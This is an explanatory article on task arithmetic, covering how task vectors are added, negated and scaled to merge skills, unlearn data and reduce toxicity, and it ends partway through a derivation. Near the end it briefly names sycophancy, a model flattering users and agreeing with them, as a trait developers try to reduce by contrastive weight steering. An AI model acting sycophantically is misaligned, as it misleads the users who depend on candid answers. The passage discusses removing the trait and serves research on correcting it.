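# Task arithmetic: adding, subtracting and scaling task vectors to edit neural networks

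## What a task vector is

Task arithmetic edits a trained neural network by adding, subtracting and scaling task vectors, which are differences between sets of weights. Practitioners use it to give one model several skills, to weaken a skill or behaviour, or to carry a skill over to data the model hasn't been trained on. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task vectors and the method under that name.

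A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers in this computation that stay fixed from one input to the next. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Engineers store the weights in matrices, layer by layer, but can also write them in a fixed order as one long list. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers speak of "weight space" and of directions and distances in it.

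Training sets these numbers by reducing a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones on a set of examples. An algorithm, usually a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples the model gets right, and researchers normally calculate it on examples kept out of training. Pre-training starts with random weights and uses a very large, broad dataset to produce a base model with weights θ0. Fine-tuning starts from θ0 and continues training on data for one task t, such as recognising traffic signs, which moves the weights to a new point, θ_t.

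### The vector and the edit

The task vector is the displacement between those two points, with the subtraction done weight by weight:

τ_t = θ_t − θ0

To edit the base model, one multiplies the task vector by a number λ, the scaling coefficient, and adds the result to the base weights:

θ_new = θ0 + λτ_t

Suppose a base model has three weights, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and fine-tuning changes them to (0.9, −1.4, 2.0). The task vector is the difference, (0.4, −0.2, 0). The third entry is zero because fine-tuning did not change that weight.

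| λ | λτ | θ_new | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, −0.2, 0) | (0.9, −1.4, 2.0) | the fine-tuned model |
| 0.5 | (0.2, −0.1, 0) | (0.7, −1.3, 2.0) | halfway between base and fine-tuned model |
| −1 | (−0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, −1.0, 2.0) | as far from the base, on the opposite side |

Substituting the definition of τ_t into the edit gives θ_new = (1 − λ)θ0 + λθ_t. When λ is between 0 and 1, the edit interpolates between the two models, and the new weights lie on the straight segment that joins them. When λ is negative or above 1, the edit extrapolates along the same line, beyond one end of the segment. Only the weights at λ = 0 and λ = 1 belong to trained models. The algebra doesn't guarantee that the network works anywhere else on the line, so only testing can show how well it performs there.

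The same formula also works with combinations of vectors. Adding τ_1 + τ_2 is meant to give the model both skills, and adding −τ is meant to remove one. For tasks related as "A is to B as C is to D", Ilharco and colleagues use τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) in place of the missing vector for task D. Averaging fine-tuned models is a special case of addition. If we add T vectors with λ = 1/T, the base weights cancel and the result is the mean of the T fine-tuned models. A larger λ moves the weights past that mean, further from the base.

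### What the method requires and what it costs

Entry-by-entry subtraction requires two lists of weights with the same length and order, so both models must share an architecture, meaning the same layers of the same sizes. Fine-tuning also must not add weights. A conventional image classifier gets a new output layer for each new set of classes, and the base model has no matching weights to subtract. Ilharco and colleagues used models that don't need a new output layer, and suggested merging only the shared weights for models that do.

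In its basic form, the method also requires a common base model. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them and rearranging their incoming and outgoing weights to match changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count (n!)^L such equivalent lists for a network with L hidden layers of n units. Two networks trained from different random starts will almost certainly have their units in different orders, so weights at the same position in their lists don't correspond. Fine-tuning from one base largely preserves the order that pre-training established. Many people fine-tune the same few base models, which makes this requirement less restrictive in practice. In late 2022, the model-sharing site Hugging Face already held over 3,000 models fine-tuned from a single version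 of the language model BERT.

Once the fine-tuned models exist, editing the base model requires only additions and multiplications, with no further training. Choosing λ well usually requires some held-out data. The edited model has as many weights as the base, so running it takes the same amount of compute. An ensemble of k models takes k times as much because it runs every model on each input and averages their outputs.

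A task vector takes as much storage as the model itself, because it has one entry for each of the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (2021), reduces this by freezing each base weight matrix W0 and learning only an update ΔW = BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. In a typical case given in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), W0 is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension (the rank) is 8, so B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. For GPT-3, LoRA can reduce the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. The task vector of a LoRA model consists of the products BA, with zeros for every matrix that fine-tuning left frozen. Adding two such vectors therefore means adding their products, B1A1 + B2A2. Adding the Bs and the As separately and then multiplying gives (B1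 + B2)(A1 + A2), which also contains the cross terms B1A2 and B2A1 that belong to neither task.

### Weight averaging before 2022

Arithmetic on weights is older than task vectors and began with averaging weights along a single training run. Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, studied running averages for convex problems, where the loss has one valley. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, brought the idea to modern deep networks as stochastic weight averaging. They took a network that was already trained or nearly so, continued SGD with a step size large enough to keep the weights moving, saved the weights at regular intervals, and averaged them. They found that SGD circles the edge of a region of good solutions without reaching its middle, and that the average lands nearer the middle. Using this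 method for ten extra passes over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raised the accuracy of one common network by 0.8 percentage points. Averaging along a run remains in use, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) describes it as a way of reducing noise that may substitute for lowering the step size late in training.

Averaging across separate runs looked less promising, since the loss of a deep network has many valleys and the midpoint between two of them may lie on a ridge. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang tested this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) by training pairs of networks on chest X-rays, photographs and drawings, then measuring performance along the straight line between the networks in each pair. Performance did not dip when both networks had started from the same pre-trained weights, but it collapsed in the middle when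 they had started from random weights, even identical ones. The fine-tuned pairs were also far closer together. On clip art, the distance was 178 for the fine-tuned pair and 822 for the pair trained from scratch. They concluded that fine-tuned models stay in one basin, a connected region of low loss.

That conclusion came from image models. On language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuned models may fall into a few loss basins rather than one. A shared base model therefore makes a low-loss path between fine-tuned models likely but not certain.

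In March 2022, *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) showed a practical use for averaging weights. It was common to fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best run, but Wortsman and colleagues averaged the runs instead. The average of 72 fine-tuned versions of one image model reached 79.97% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the best single version's 80.38%. A "greedy soup", which adds a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, reached 81.03%. The same recipe on a much larger model reached 90.94%, then a record. The paper also uses task vectors, though not by that name. To explain which pairs of models were worth averaging, Wortsman and colleagues treated the base model as the origin and measured the angle between θ_1 − θ0 and θ_2 − θ0. Pairs at wider angles tended to gain more.

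All the models in that main experiment had learned the same task. In August 2022, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues used interpolation to improve a general image model on a task it did badly (*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*). They fine-tuned the model on that task, then moved the original weights only part of the way towards the fine-tuned ones. At about a quarter of the way, the model had gained around 50 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits and lost almost none on CIFAR-10, a test of everyday objects. In later terminology, this is adding one task vector with λ = 0.25.

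The December 2022 paper went beyond averaging models by treating the displacement as an object that can be negated, added to others or used in an analogy. Most earlier work had interpolated between trained models, whereas subtracting a task vector moves the weights from the base model in the direction opposite the fine-tuned one. Model merging, the broader practice of combining the weights of several models into one, has since become routine. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, puts the share of merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, at roughly 30%.

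### CLIP and the eight-task test

Much of the evidence on task arithmetic comes from one set of tasks and one family of image models, CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. For each batch of N pairs, training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the N true pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairings do not. To classify a picture, one feeds the names or descriptions of the possible classes to the text encoder and picks the class whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it needs no training on those classes.

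It also suits task arithmetic, because a new task needs only new class names and no new output layer. Ilharco and colleagues kept the classification layer that the text encoder produces frozen during fine-tuning. They used three sizes of CLIP, labelled ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 (the last is the largest), and eight tasks that have since become the standard test. For the smallest model they report these accuracies, in per cent:

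| Task | Content | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | makes and models of car | 59.6 | 79.2 | 55.2 |
| DTD | textures | 44.1 | 78.7 | 49.3 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images of land use | 45.9 | 98.6 | 47.2 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 32.5 | 98.5 | 39.1 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 48.7 | 99.6 | 42.5 |
| RESISC45 | scenes from above | 60.7 | 95.0 | 53.2 |
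| SUN397 | indoor and outdoor scenes | 63.2 | 75.1 | 54.6 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 31.5 | 97.2 | 44.7 |

The last column shows why an edit should be tested on more than the target task. ImageNet is the control task here, meaning that an edit should leave performance on it unchanged. The base model scores 63.4% on ImageNet, but ordinary fine-tuning on traffic signs lowers this to 39.1%, so the full task vector (λ = 1) already has a large side effect. For language models, the control is often perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

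The middle columns also show that raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks. A score of 75% would be excellent on SUN397 but poor on MNIST, and a plain average over the eight tasks would hide that difference. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy, which is the edited model's accuracy on a task divided by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. An edited model that gets 72% on Cars has a normalised accuracy of 72 / 79.2, or about 91%. By the figures in the table, the unedited base model already has a normalised accuracy of about 55% on average and 84% on SUN397, so a normalised accuracy of 80% is less impressive than it looks.

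### The other "task vector"

Since 2023, "task vector" has also meant a vector of activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input, that captures a task from examples in the prompt. Picking up a task this way, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for example, a language model may continue with "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) looked for where the model holds the rule. They ran a model on examples followed by a dummy query and copied the activations at the last arrow in one middle layer. Then they ran the model on a new query with no examples and inserted the copied vector at the same spot. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the model without examples or vector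 reached only 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues credit the term "task vector" to Ilharco's group and acknowledge in a footnote that they are giving it a second meaning. Their vector is an activation from a single pass through an unchanged model, and it has as many entries as one layer is wide. A task vector in weight space has an entry for every weight and requires fine-tuning a model. Other papers on in-context learning have kept the name. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, defines the task vector as an internal embedding extracted from a prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that closely related vectors are called "function vectors" and "in-context vectors".

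## Adding task vectors to build one model for several tasks

To build one model for T tasks, one fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each task and computes the T task vectors. One then sums the vectors, multiplies the sum by λ and adds the result to the base weights:

θ_new = θ0 + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T)

The three-weight base model from the earlier example has weights (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and task vector (0.4, −0.2, 0). If fine-tuning on a second task gives the task vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the two vectors add up to (0.5, 0, 0.3), and with λ = 0.5 the new weights are (0.75, −1.2, 2.15). The second weight doesn't change, because the first task lowered it by 0.2 and the second raised it by the same amount.

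The usual alternative is joint training on all the tasks, which requires all the data in one place and usually more training whenever someone wants another task. With addition, people can fine-tune their own copies of the model and exchange only weights, without sharing data. However, adding the other tasks' vectors can reduce the model's accuracy on each task.

### The 2022 image experiments

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of the eight image tasks for 2,000 steps with batches of 128 images, then added the task vectors in every pair. The 28 sums averaged 98.9% normalised accuracy on their two tasks, so one set of weights did almost as well as two specialised models. The researchers also added each pair at λ = 0.5, which averages the weights of the two fine-tuned models, and compared the results with ensembles of the same two models. The ensembles were slightly more accurate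 on average, but the accuracies of the two methods had a correlation of 0.99.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* next tested all 2^8 = 256 subsets of the eight vectors. Accuracy averaged over all eight tasks rose with the number of vectors, and the best sum of all eight reached 91.2%. The average rose because each added vector brings a large gain on its own task, while a model with fewer vectors is also scored on tasks it hasn't learned. Averaged over only the tasks whose vectors were added, accuracy fell from 98.9% with two vectors to 91.2% with eight.

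The 91.2% is for the best model that addition produced, but the plot showing it doesn't identify which of the three CLIP sizes that was. Later replications suggest it was the largest. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated the eight-task sum and got normalised accuracies of 76.5% for ViT-B/32, 80.0% for ViT-B/16 and 88.8% for ViT-L/14. It tried 21 values of λ between 0 and 1 and kept the one with the highest average on held-out data, which favoured the method. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) reports 76.9%, 77.2% and 90.1% for the same three sizes. Only ViT-L/14 comes near 91.2% in either replication, so anyone using a smaller CLIP should expect 80% or less.

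The larger model does better partly because it starts with a higher normalised accuracy. Based on the per-task accuracies that Ilharco and colleagues give, the unedited ViT-L/14 has a normalised accuracy of about 69% on these tasks, against 55% for ViT-B/32. In the two replications, addition also closed more of the gap between base and fine-tuned performance for the larger model, about two thirds for ViT-L/14 against slightly under half for ViT-B/32. Size helps less reliably in other settings. On text tasks with three sizes of the language model T5, Iurada and colleagues got 88.0%, 90.6% and 85.3%, the last from the largest model.

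### Borrowing vectors from public models

Adding a task vector from someone else's fine-tuned model may also improve performance on a single target task. To test this on text, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on four classification tasks and found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face. They tried adding each model's task vector to their own fine-tuned models, and used held-out validation data to choose the best vector and coefficient for each target task.

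All four scores rose slightly, by an average of 0.5 points. The score for recognising paraphrases rose from 88.5 to 89.3, and the score for judging grammatical acceptability rose from 52.3 to 53.0. The scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another and for classifying the sentiment of film reviews each rose by 0.2 points.

Choosing the best of hundreds of candidates inflates its measured gain on the data used for choosing. Suppose none of the 427 vectors had any real effect, and the limited size of the validation set made each measured change vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of 427 independent changes would be about three standard deviations above zero, so the chosen vector would seem to add 1.5 points. Trying several coefficients for each vector increases this bias by adding more candidates. Measuring the chosen vector again on new test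 examples removes the bias, but a vector chosen by luck will then show little or no gain.

A half-point gain after such a wide search is weak evidence that public vectors help. At most, it suggests that a pool of 427 vectors contains something slightly useful for each target. It gives no reason to expect a gain from a vector picked at random or because its task sounds related.

### Angles between task vectors

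To understand why sums work at all, Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between task vectors. They used cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths:

cos(τ_1, τ_2) = (τ_1 · τ_2) / (‖τ_1‖ ‖τ_2‖)

The dot product in the numerator multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and sums the results. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are orthogonal (at a right angle).

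For the eight tasks plus ImageNet, most cosine similarities between task vectors were between 0.01 and 0.03. The exceptions were between related tasks. Handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN) had a cosine of 0.18, and traffic signs, many of which show numbers, had a cosine of 0.06 with each of them. The two sets of aerial and satellite images, EuroSAT and RESISC45, had a cosine of 0.05. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that the vectors combine with little interference because they are nearly orthogonal.

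However, almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. For two random vectors of length 1 with d entries, each product in the dot product has a size of around 1/d and is as likely to be negative as positive. Most of these products cancel out, so the dot product typically has a size of about 1/√d. With 100 million weights, roughly the size of CLIP's smaller image encoders, that is 0.0001. Vectors unrelated to each other or to any task would therefore also have a near-zero cosine.

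By this standard the measured cosines are large. A value of 0.02 is 200 times the typical chance value, and all 36 pairs came out positive, whereas about half of random pairs would be negative. The factor of 200 is probably too high, because it holds only if fine-tuning spreads its changes evenly over all directions. If most of the change lies in a few thousand directions, chance alone can produce cosines of 0.01 or 0.02, but not the consistent sign. Task vectors from one base model therefore seem to share a small common component.

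Low cosines also occur between tasks that are plainly related. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on the same task in different languages. Their vectors were expected to be similar, but the cosines were low, even for English and German. *DivMerge* (2025) describes near-zero cosines as well known for language tasks generally. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two tasks are unrelated, although a clearly raised one, as with the digits, probably means they have something in common.

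### Why orthogonal vectors can still interfere

The cosine compares only weights, while interference is a change in outputs. For a small step, adding τ_1 changes the output on an input x by approximately τ_1 · ∇f(x; θ0), where ∇f is the gradient, the list of how strongly each weight affects that output. Task 2's outputs stay the same only if this product is zero for every input of task 2, a condition that Iurada and colleagues set out and that doesn't involve τ_2.

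A task vector τ_1 can be orthogonal to τ_2 and still change the outputs on task 2, even though τ_2 is built from the gradients of those outputs. Suppose a model has two weights, and task 2 has two pictures, A with gradient (1, 1) and B with gradient (−1, 1). Fine-tuning that raises both outputs equally moves the weights along the sum of the gradients, giving τ_2 = (0, 2). Adding τ_1 = (1, 0) from another task, which is orthogonal to τ_2, raises the output on A by 1 and lowers the output on B by 1. The cosine between τ_1 and τ_2 is zero because it reflects only the sum of these two changes, which cancel.

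The vectors in the three-weight example at the start of this section, (0.4, −0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), are also orthogonal, yet they cancelled at the second weight. In a real network, the gradients also change as the weights move, so even a vector that meets the condition at θ0 may interfere once λ is large.

Recent theory replaces the plain angle between task vectors with one that takes the data into account. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), each task has a matrix Σ_t that determines how much a change in each direction matters for it, and task vectors should be orthogonal under that weighting to merge well. Ordinary orthogonality is the right condition only when all directions matter equally, so that Σ_t is proportional to the identity matrix. A more direct check, which *CrossMean* (2026) attributes to Yoshida and colleagues, is to multiply the task vector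 by the base model's gradients. A single cosine over the whole network can also miss overlap inside individual layers, so *Task Singular Vectors* (2025) compares the main directions of change within each layer and relates interference to the cosine between them.

Tests of the original conjecture appear to conflict. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) measured how much of each fine-tuned model's gain over the base survived in the sum, and found no correlation with the cosine between that task's vector and the merged vector. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Xiong and colleagues raised the cosines between task vectors while keeping each model's own performance fixed, and the merged model collapsed.

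The second result is more informative about angles between tasks, because the experiment changed those angles directly. The correlation test used each vector's angle to the sum. For nearly orthogonal vectors, that angle depends mostly on length, because the sum points closer to longer vectors, so the test could have come out the same whether or not the angles between tasks matter. The evidence suggests that strongly aligned vectors can ruin a merge, but a cosine near zero is too common to predict a good one. Some overlap may even help, since adding the MNIST vector alone can improve accuracy on SVHN.

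### From eight tasks to twenty

Researchers have since extended the eight-task test to 14 and 20 image tasks. *Task Alignment* (de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies for plain addition, with λ chosen on validation data. The last column of the table, calculated from these figures, is the merged model's gain over the base divided by the gain from separate fine-tuning. This ratio makes task sets of different difficulty easier to compare.

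| Model | Tasks | Base model (%) | Sum of task vectors (%) | Separate fine-tuned models (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 48.3 | 71.1 | 92.8 | 51% |
| ViT-B/32 | 14 | 57.2 | 65.2 | 90.9 | 24% |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 91.3 | 18% |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 64.7 | 84.9 | 95.8 | 65% |
| ViT-L/14 | 14 | 68.2 | 79.4 | 94.3 | 43% |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 65.2 | 76.0 | 94.7 | 37% |

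With 20 tasks, addition improves the smaller model by an average of 6.5 points over the base model, out of a possible 35, which hardly justifies 20 rounds of fine-tuning. The larger model keeps twice the share of its possible gain, but still loses most of it. The added tasks differ from the original eight, so some of the decline may come from the kind of tasks added, not their number. *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases* (2025) describes the same general pattern, with merged models falling further behind both separate and joint training as the number of tasks grows.

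Geometry explains part of this. The sum of eight orthogonal vectors of equal length is √8 ≈ 2.8 times as long as each one, and the sum of 20 is about 4.5 times as long. λ would have to be about 0.35 for eight tasks and 0.22 for 20 to keep the merged model as close to the base as a single fine-tuned model. The merged model would then contain only that fraction of each task's vector, while the number of other vectors that can disturb a task's outputs grows from seven to 19.

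Although adding task vectors lowers accuracy, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues showed in 2024 that the summed vector still contains most of the information for each task. They built a mask for each task, a list of which entries of the sum to keep and which to set to zero, and recovered over 99% of the single-task accuracy. They attribute this to different tasks relying mostly on different weights. To choose the right mask, however, the user has to know which task an input belongs to before running the model, which plain addition is supposed to make unnecessary.

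Editing the vectors before summing them loses much less accuracy. In the test by de Jorge and colleagues, the method from *Task Singular Vectors* reached 85.8% on eight tasks with ViT-B/32, almost 15 points above plain addition. This advantage may be partly specific to CLIP classification, where the frozen text encoder lets researchers score a merged model immediately. De Jorge and colleagues also merged image and laser-scan encoders for tasks such as estimating depth and labelling the objects in a street scene, then trained a new output module for each task. In these tests, simple methods such as task arithmetic performed surprisingly well compared with more elaborate ones.

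## Subtracting a task vector to weaken a skill or behaviour

To weaken a behaviour by subtraction, one first has to strengthen it. One fine-tunes a copy of the base model on the unwanted behaviour, such as writing insults, computes the task vector, and moves the base model the opposite way:

θ_new = θ0 − λτ

Researchers call this negation. The fine-tuned copy only supplies the direction, and one can delete it afterwards.

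For a very small λ, the logic is simple. If a step along τ lowers the loss on the target task, an equal step backwards raises it by about the same amount. Larger steps extrapolate along the line through the base and fine-tuned models, which is riskier than interpolating between them. Suppose the loss is convex along the line, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. Between the two models, the loss is then at most the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, so if both ends do well, every point between them does too. Behind the base model, convexity gives a lower bound instead:

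L(θ0 − λτ) ≥ L(θ0) + λ[L(θ0) − L(θ0 + τ)]

The bracketed term is the improvement from fine-tuning. On the target task, the loss rises by at least λ times that improvement, as intended. The inequality puts no upper limit on the damage to a control task. It also relies on the loss being convex, which needn't be true of real networks.

### The 2022 experiments on images and text

Ilharco and colleagues negated the vectors of the eight CLIP tasks one at a time, with ImageNet as the control task. They compared negation with gradient ascent, which fine-tunes on the target task to raise the loss, and with a random vector that has the same magnitude as the task vector in each layer. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the eight tasks.

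| CLIP model and test | Base | Fine-tuned on target | Gradient ascent | Random vector | Negated task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, target tasks | 48.3 | 90.2 | 2.7 | 45.7 | 24.0 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 63.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| ViT-B/16, target tasks | 55.2 | 92.5 | 1.9 | 53.1 | 21.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 68.3 | 58.3 | 0.7 | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| ViT-L/14, target tasks | 64.8 | 94.0 | 3.9 | 60.9 | 19.0 |
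| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.6 | 16.3 | 72.9 | 72.9 |

Subtracting the task vector from ViT-L/14 lowered its accuracy on the target task by 45.8 points and on ImageNet, the control task, by 2.6 points. A random vector that lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount lowered target accuracy by only 3.9 points, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Gradient ascent removed the target skill almost completely but also destroyed performance on the control task.

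The table overstates negation's advantage over gradient ascent, because Ilharco and colleagues adjusted the strength of the negation but not of the ascent. In an appendix, they moved the base model only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model, and this gave better trade-offs than negation. They recommend this approach when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. Negation still has the advantage that it can use ordinary fine-tuned models, many of which are already public.

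The averages also combine very different results. On ViT-L/14, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on indoor and outdoor scenes (SUN397) fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that the scenes overlapped too much with ImageNet, so they removed the overlapping classes from the control task, but scene accuracy still fell only to 48.1%. They also found that subtraction tended to reduce accuracy more on tasks where fine-tuning had improved it more, and scenes had the smallest gain of the eight tasks. This may explain why negation was less effective at removing the ability to recognise celebrities' faces than the ability to read printed words. It also limits the method's usefulness, since the skills people most want to remove may be ones the base model already has.

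For text, the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity scores and subtracted the resulting task vector. They then had each model generate 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial" and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
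|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | over 10^10 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |

Negation did better on both measures than the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on harmless comments. The effect was weaker in smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. The drop in GPT-2 Small was from 37 toxic texts to 25, which could easily be chance.

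### Setting the strength with a control task

For the image models, Ilharco and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and chose the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy. For GPT-2, they chose the largest λ that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5. Later tests on CLIP, including those on linearised models, have mostly used the 95% rule. It makes methods easy to compare by their target accuracy, because all are allowed the same loss of ImageNet accuracy.

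The rule also affects what the control figures show. For ViT-L/14, the limit was 71.7%, and the edited models averaged 72.9%. For GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose by exactly the permitted 0.5. Small side effects were a condition for selecting the edit, so the finding about negation is how far the target metric fell within that limit.

A more serious problem is that the rule protects only what the control task measures. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, checked every other skill after each subtraction. They worked with a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and subtracted the vectors of ten simulated skills, such as opening a drawer, one at a time. At λ = 1 the results fell into three groups:

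- Five target skills dropped to a success rate of 15% or less, while the other skills kept 58% of their original success on average.
- Three target skills resisted, and two of these still succeeded every time.
- Two subtractions removed the target skill and brought down nearly everything else with it.

For each of the five skills that subtraction could isolate, Wang and colleagues then chose the smallest λ that reduced the skill's success rate to zero, and tested the robot from new starting positions. Each target skill failed in all 20 attempts. The other skills kept 52% of their original success rate on average, but this ranged from 78% after one edit to 4% after another, and every edit badly harmed at least one unrelated skill. Subtracting several skills together did more damage, and with three or more the robot could no longer perform any skill.

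Robot control is a hard test because a small error early in a movement can spoil the rest of it, whereas an image classifier makes a single decision. But the CLIP experiments checked for side effects on only one task, ImageNet, and an average over that dataset could hide similar damage to particular skills.

### Unlearning in language models

Unlearning has a stricter aim than reducing toxicity, because the edited model should behave as if it had never trained on certain data, such as one person's private details. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses three common unlearning benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. MUSE tests forgetting of news articles and books. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity that a model learned during its general training.

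TOFU allows a clean test, because researchers can train a second model on only the authors to be kept and use it as the standard. It also makes subtraction less of a leap. The starting point is a model θ_full that has trained on all the authors, and the vector comes from fine-tuning the base model on the unwanted authors alone, which gives θ_f:

θ_new = θ_full − (θ_f − θ0)

If the effects of training on the two groups of authors added up, θ_full would equal θ0 + τ_f + τ_r, where τ_f is the task vector for the authors to forget and τ_r is the one for the authors to retain. Subtracting τ_f would then leave θ0 + τ_r, the model trained only on the retained authors. Here the edit undoes earlier training and doesn't have to move the weights past those of the base model.

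Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two small Llama models in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. The table shows their results for the 1-billion-weight model, averaged over the three forgetting tasks. Extraction strength measures how readily a model reproduces the answers word for word, and utility measures how well it keeps its other knowledge.

| Model | Extraction, authors to forget | Extraction, authors to keep | Utility |
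|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Trained without the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.244 | 0.199 |
| NPO+ (training that also uses retained data) | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.493 |
| Plain negation | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 |
| Negation with a factor for each weight | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 |

Plain negation removes knowledge of the unwanted authors about as thoroughly as if the model had never been trained on them, but it also removes almost three quarters of the model's verbatim recall for the authors it should retain. The training data has the same kind of questions and answers for every author, so the vector for one group contains changes that the other group relies on. Similar tasks in general have this problem. Cai and colleagues found that most of the 30 largest entries of a negated vector pushed the weights in a direction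 that raises the loss on the retained authors.

Their remedy multiplies each entry of the vector by its own factor between 0 and 1:

w_i = |g_f,i| / (|g_f,i| + |g_r,i|)

Here g_f,i and g_r,i are the gradients of the loss with respect to weight i on the data to forget and the data to retain. The factor is near 1 for a weight that matters mainly to the data to forget and near 0 for one that matters mainly to the data to retain. The version in the table squares the gradients, which pushes the factors closer to 0 or 1. This version doubles the retained recall and beats every training-based method in the comparison on that measure, but reaches only 55% of the standard. It also requires some of the retained data, which plain negation doesn't.

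Outside a benchmark, there may be no copy of the model from before it saw the unwanted text. One can still fine-tune the current model further on that text and subtract the change, but the model already knows the text. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) suggests that the resulting vector mixes the influence of the unwanted data with the model's existing knowledge, which weakens forgetting. It uses checkpoints saved earlier in training instead. *DUSK* (2025), another unlearning benchmark, includes a method that first applies gradient ascent to the unwanted text, presumably so that there is something to relearn, then retrains on the text and subtracts the change from retraining. Neither approach is easy to apply to WMDP, where the dangerous knowledge may be scattered throughout pre-training.

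### Subtracting the difference between opposite fine-tunings

Developers may want to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Fine-tuning a model on sycophantic answers makes it more sycophantic, but also moves it towards the topics, length and layout of those answers. Simply subtracting the resulting task vector therefore pushes the model away from all of these together.

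Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, therefore uses two fine-tunings. One copy of the base model trains on answers that show the trait and another on answers to the same questions that show its opposite. Write the two task vectors as τ₊ = c + s and τ₋ = c − s, where c is the change that both fine-tunings share and s is the change due to the trait. Subtracting one from the other gives:

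τ₊ − τ₋ = (c + s) − (c − s) = 2s

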